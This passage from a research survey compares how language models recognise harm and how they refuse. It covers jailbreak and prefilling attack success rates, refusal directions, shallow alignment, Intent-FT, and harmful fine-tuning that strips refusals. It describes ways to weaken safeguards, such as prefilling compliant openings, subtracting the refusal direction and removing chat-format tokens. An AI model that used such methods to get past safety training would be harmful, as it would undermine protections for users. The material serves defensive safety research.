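Vicuna-7B and MPT-30B-Chat both identified nearly every harmful intention, but Vicuna then gave harmful answers 0.3% of the time and MPT 19.3%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the models' inherent safety. If they are right, an ordinary attack test doesn't measure that kind of safety well. On SAP200, the test set that the 0.3% and 19.3% figures appear to come from, the undefended failure rate was 73% for Vicuna-7B, 82% for DeepSeek-67B-Chat and 90% for MPT-30B-Chat. When DeepSeek stated the intention first, its failure rate fell to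 1.6%, close to Vicuna's, although its undefended rate was nearer to MPT's.

Some of the gap may come from the scoring. On DAN, where GPT-3.5 graded the answers, Vicuna-7B failed 3.4% of the time and MPT-30B-Chat 5.4%. On SAP200, the researchers checked answers against a list of refusal phrases, so some of MPT's refusals may have been counted as failures because they were worded differently.

A model can also refuse without saying what is wrong with a request. Llama-2-7B-Chat stated the intention less often than the other models because it tended to refuse straight away.

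### Harm and refusal as separate signals

Zhao and colleagues, who found harmfulness and refusal at different tokens, also checked whether models still register harm when a jailbreak succeeds. Their score compares a model's activation $h_l$ at the last token of the request with its average activations on 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples, over all $L$ layers:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\left[\cos(h_l,\mu_l^{\text{harmful}}) - \cos(h_l,\mu_l^{\text{harmless}})\right].$$

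A positive score means that the request looks harmful from the inside. The table gives the percentage of successful jailbreaks with a positive score.

| Model | Optimised suffixes | Persuasion | Prompt templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 100 | 41.6 | 100 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 91.0 | 65.0 | 100 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 100 | 75.0 | 53.5 |

The score doesn't just flag everything. Among harmless prompts that the models had wrongly refused, it classed between 78.5% and 100% as harmless.

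Under suffix attacks, the models nearly always detected the harm but complied anyway, so a borrowed intent statement would add little information. Persuasion, which rewords a request to make it sound reasonable, hid the harm from Llama 2 more than half the time, so a statement should be more useful there. This is an inference, since Zhao and colleagues didn't test borrowed statements. A plain-language statement placed just before the answer may also affect a model in ways that an internal signal doesn't.

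Strengthening the harm signal affects models differently. When the researchers pushed harmless instructions along the harmfulness direction, Llama 3 refused up to 94% of them, nearly as many as with the refusal direction (100%). In Qwen2 and Llama 2, the harmfulness direction produced far fewer refusals than the refusal direction. This is consistent with Qwen-2.5-7B's small gain from borrowed intent statements. But the match may be a coincidence, because Llama 2 showed the same pattern even though it refuses very readily.

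A simplified model shows how two recipients can register the same harm and behave differently. Suppose that activations along a direction $u$ represent harm, that activations along a perpendicular direction $w$ produce refusal, and that a later layer computes

$$h' = h + k\,\max(0,\; u\cdot h - b)\,w.$$

Safety training sets the threshold $b$ and the strength $k$ of the link between the harm signal $u \cdot h$ and refusal. If a borrowed statement raises the signal from 1 to 4 and the threshold is 2, the push towards refusal is 2 when $k = 1$ but only 0.2 when $k = 0.1$. *Knowing without Acting* (2026) reports that strengthening harm recognition does not restore refusal once the components that produce refusal are disabled, which corresponds to $k = 0$.

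The formula also shows why harm can still affect refusal when the cosine between the two directions is small. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026), a study of one multilingual model, the harm directions for English and several Indian languages were very similar midway through the network, with cosines of 0.90 to 0.95. The change in activations that accompanied a refusal was largest in the late layers, and its cosine with the harm direction was at most 0.10 at every layer. The model could therefore detect harm about equally in each language and still refuse unevenly, so improving detection further would not necessarily make its refusals more even.

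### What post-training adds

Refusal seems to come mostly from post-training, the stages after pretraining. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) traced this in OLMo-3-7B, whose developers publish checkpoints from throughout its training. The directions that separate moral from neutral texts had almost settled by the end of pretraining (a cosine of 0.999 with their final pretrained form). Supervised fine-tuning rotated them by about 40 degrees, and later stages left them there. The refusal direction had a cosine of only 0.155 with its closest counterpart in the pretrained model, about twice the level expected by chance, so pretraining supplies at most a trace of it.

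Model families may also differ in what triggers refusal. In OLMo-3, refusal responded to a single harm signal and hardly at all to broader moral content. In Llama-3.1-8B, it responded to the broader content, while the Qwen2.5-7B sample was too small to tell. GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model, responded to harm, but its own written reasoning could move it towards or away from refusing. Only OLMo-3 received the full causal test, which used 42 matched pairs of requests, so these differences are tentative. If they hold up, a statement that a request is dishonest or cruel might influence a Llama recipient but have little effect on OLMo, which would need a statement about the harm.

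*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) comes closer to testing an actual transfer. When the refusal direction of pretrained Llama-3.1-8B was added to a supervised fine-tuned version, that version refused 85% of inputs, more than the pretrained model did with the same direction. The direction worked less well on Meta's Instruct version. The paper suggests that preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, may have reduced the Instruct version's tendency to refuse. All three models share an ancestor and an architecture, so neither can explain the difference.

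### When safety training changes mainly the opening

Yeo and colleagues built Intent-FT in response to a weakness that Qi and colleagues had described in 2024 under the name shallow alignment. Safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. The model learns to open with a phrase such as "I'm sorry, but", while its predictions for the rest of a harmful answer stay much as they were. The chance of a harmful answer is then roughly

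$$P(\text{harmful answer}) = P(\text{compliant opening}) \times P(\text{harmful continuation} \mid \text{compliant opening}).$$

Suppose the two factors are 90% and 95%, so the model gives a harmful answer about 86% of the time. A defence that supplies only a refusing opening might cut the first factor to 10% and the total to 9.5%. But an attacker who can prefill the answer sets the first factor to 100%, and the total rises to 95%. This is why SafeDecoding's two-token correction failed against prefilling.

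A warning in the prompt remains in the model's context while it writes, so it can also affect the continuation. Yeo and colleagues' prefilling results show how much this effect varies. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in per cent.

| Defence | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41 | 56 |
| Reminder to be responsible | 14 | 32 |
| Two examples of refusals | 32 | 51 |
| Intention Analysis | 10 | 36 |
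| Safety fine-tuning | 23 | 61 |
| Intent-FT | 3 | 3 |

The same reminder removed about two thirds of the successful attacks on Llama and less than half of those on Qwen. Extra training on plain refusals helped Llama but made Qwen slightly worse, as one would expect if the training taught Qwen little more than the opening words of a refusal.

Whether a model refuses can also depend on the few fixed tokens between the request and the answer. When Zhao and colleagues removed these tokens, refusals of plainly harmful requests fell from 100% to 85.3% for Llama 2, from 96.0% to 58.9% for Llama 3 and from 98.0% to 81.3% for Qwen2. An operator who inserts borrowed text into a prompt needs to keep the receiving model's chat format intact, or the insertion could prevent some of the refusals it was meant to add.

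### Refusal circuits under three kinds of training

The most systematic comparison of training methods is by Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*. They started from the pretrained versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B and taught each to refuse in three ways:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) had the model imitate safe answers.
- Reasoning-augmented SFT added an explanation of why the request was safe or harmful before each answer.
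- ORPO, a form of preference training, made good answers more probable than rejected ones.

Both kinds of SFT used 16,000 harmless prompts and 4,000 safety prompts. ORPO needs a rejected answer for every prompt, so it used a different set of 11,179 prompts. Some of its effects may come from this difference in data.

The three training methods produced very different receiving models from the same pretrained model. After SFT, Gemma had an attack success rate of 44.2% on WildJailbreak and an over-refusal rate of 36.0% on XSTest. These rates were 38.6% and 0.8% after reasoning-augmented SFT, and 3.4% and 31.6% after ORPO.

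The researchers then looked for each model's refusal circuit, the components that cause it to refuse. They tested attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and MLP blocks, which process each token's activations separately. For each component, they copied its activations from a run on one prompt into a run on another and measured how much the model's tendency to refuse changed. In the table, components with positive numbers promote refusal and those with negative numbers suppress it.

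| Model | SFT | Reasoning-augmented SFT | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | One attention head dominates (−0.33) | One late MLP dominates (+0.90) | Spread across MLPs |
| Gemma-2-9B | Spread evenly over heads and MLPs | Uneven, mostly MLPs (−0.44 and +0.25) | Spread evenly over heads and MLPs |
| Qwen3-8B | Late MLPs promote refusal | A late MLP suppresses refusal (−0.36) | Late MLPs promote refusal (up to +0.48) |

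The training method matters, since each row changes from left to right. Architecture matters too, because Qwen relied mainly on MLPs under every method while Llama did not. In all three models, the refusal directions from SFT and ORPO were more similar to each other than either was to the direction from reasoning-augmented SFT. A donor and recipient with the same architecture may be a poor match if one learned to refuse by reasoning and the other by imitation.

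The details are less certain than the overall pattern. When the researchers resampled the prompts, the ranking of Gemma's components was fairly unstable for SFT and ORPO (correlations of 0.45 and 0.39) but very stable for reasoning-augmented SFT (0.93). Two runs of the same Gemma ORPO model also gave different refusal results for 18 of 256 harmless prompts. The paper attributes some versions' weakness against role-play and similar attacks to a concentration of refusal in the attention heads of the Llama and Gemma SFT models, but this contradicts its own measurements, which show Gemma's refusal spread evenly.

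These differences affect how well steering works. Adding each model's own refusal direction in the layers where it was strongest lowered the WildJailbreak ASR by 18.8 percentage points for Gemma after reasoning-augmented SFT and by 8 points after plain SFT. Gemma's scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, barely changed. At half the strength used on Gemma, Llama's scores fell from 28.5–35.5%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, to 0–4%, so a strength that works for one recipient could make another useless.

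Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, compared the circuits through which different refusal vectors act in the same model. They obtained vectors for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B in three ways, one by averaging activations and two by training. The vectors pointed in rather different directions, with cosine similarities of 0.10 to 0.42, but acted through largely the same circuits. When they compared a smaller circuit for one vector with a larger circuit for another, the larger one contained about 90% or more of the smaller one's connections. A circuit found with one vector also reproduced most of the effect of the others.

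This is encouraging for transfer, because a borrowed direction may not need to match the native one closely. It also limits what the direction can do, because it has to act through whatever refusal circuit the recipient already has. Cheng and colleagues learned every vector in the model they steered, so their results don't directly support either conclusion for borrowed vectors.

### What Intent-FT changes inside a model

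Yeo and colleagues examined how learning to state intents had changed their models. They used a technique called the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to activations from intermediate layers to show the words each layer makes most likely. In unmodified Llama, harmful requests produced "cannot" in earlier layers and "I" in later ones, as in "I cannot help", while harmless requests produced "Here". In the Intent-FT version, both kinds of request produced words such as "first", "the" and "to", which typically open an intent statement.

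The refusal direction was also smaller in the Intent-FT models than in the unmodified ones, and removing it disabled refusal much less effectively. When the researchers plotted the activations, harmful and harmless requests were still clearly separate. The models had kept the distinction but did not express it as an immediate choice between refusing and helping. When the researchers swapped directions between versions, the Intent-FT model's direction was much less effective at disabling refusal in the unmodified model than that model's own direction.

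The usual way of measuring a refusal direction explains this fairly well. At the end of the prompt, an unmodified model is about to refuse a harmful request and answer a harmless one. An Intent-FT model is about to write an intent statement in both cases. As a rough sketch,

$$r_{\text{unmodified}} \approx r_{\text{harm}} + r_{\text{refusal}}, \qquad r_{\text{Intent-FT}} \approx r_{\text{harm}}.$$

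A model defended by stated intent may therefore be a poor donor of a refusal direction, though this is an inference from these results. Rescaling the vector, as the alignment-map methods do, would restore its length but not the missing part. Measuring the direction after the intent statement, just before the model refuses, might recover that part. Yeo and colleagues used the directions to remove refusal, so their experiments don't show how well either direction would strengthen refusal in another model. Because harmful and harmless requests remain separate, an Intent-FT model could still be a good donor of a harm detector.

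Intent-FT gives limited protection against people who have the model's weights. Subtracting twice the refusal direction still let a substantial share of jailbreaks succeed. This stronger edit lowered the Intent-FT Llama's accuracy on questions about hazardous biology from 70.3% to 60.7%, whereas a gentler edit to Llama without Intent-FT raised it from 70.7% to 74.3%. Because the two models were edited differently, the difference may come more from the edits than from Intent-FT.

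### After further fine-tuning

A recipient may be trained further after acquiring a defence, either for a new task or to remove its refusals. The clearest results concern native defences. After harmful fine-tuning by Yeo and colleagues, undefended Llama and Qwen gave fully harmful answers to about 70% of plain requests. Intention Analysis lowered this only to 62% for Llama and 54% for Qwen. In one example, the fine-tuned model correctly labels the request as harmful and then fulfils it.

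The training had changed the models' predictions mostly in the first few tokens of harmful answers. Yeo and colleagues call this "shallow misalignment", the mirror image of shallow alignment. A borrowed intent statement would probably fail in the same way, because these models complied even with a correct statement already in the prompt. Intent-FT remained effective with the help of ten safety examples mixed into the attacker's data. The same number of ordinary safety examples did little for models given extra training on plain refusals, which ended up at 60% for Llama and 65% for Qwen. Distillation may have the same weakness, because refusals learned from a donor's text are also stored in weights that later training can change.

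Models' ability to recognise harm seems to outlast their refusals under fine-tuning. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The models began to accept new harmful requests, but the harm score on those requests hardly changed. The refusal representation also changed little, so fine-tuning may instead affect how later layers use these signals. The researchers tested only this narrow kind of fine-tuning, and broader training could alter the signals themselves.

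An operator who expects to retrain a recipient model has reason to prefer defences that don't rely on the model itself to refuse. A detector that reads the recipient's activations and returns a fixed refusal could keep working after retraining, though it would need retesting each time. Retraining the recipient can't weaken an external input guard. The operator could also add a safety weight difference again after each round of training, as in RESTA.
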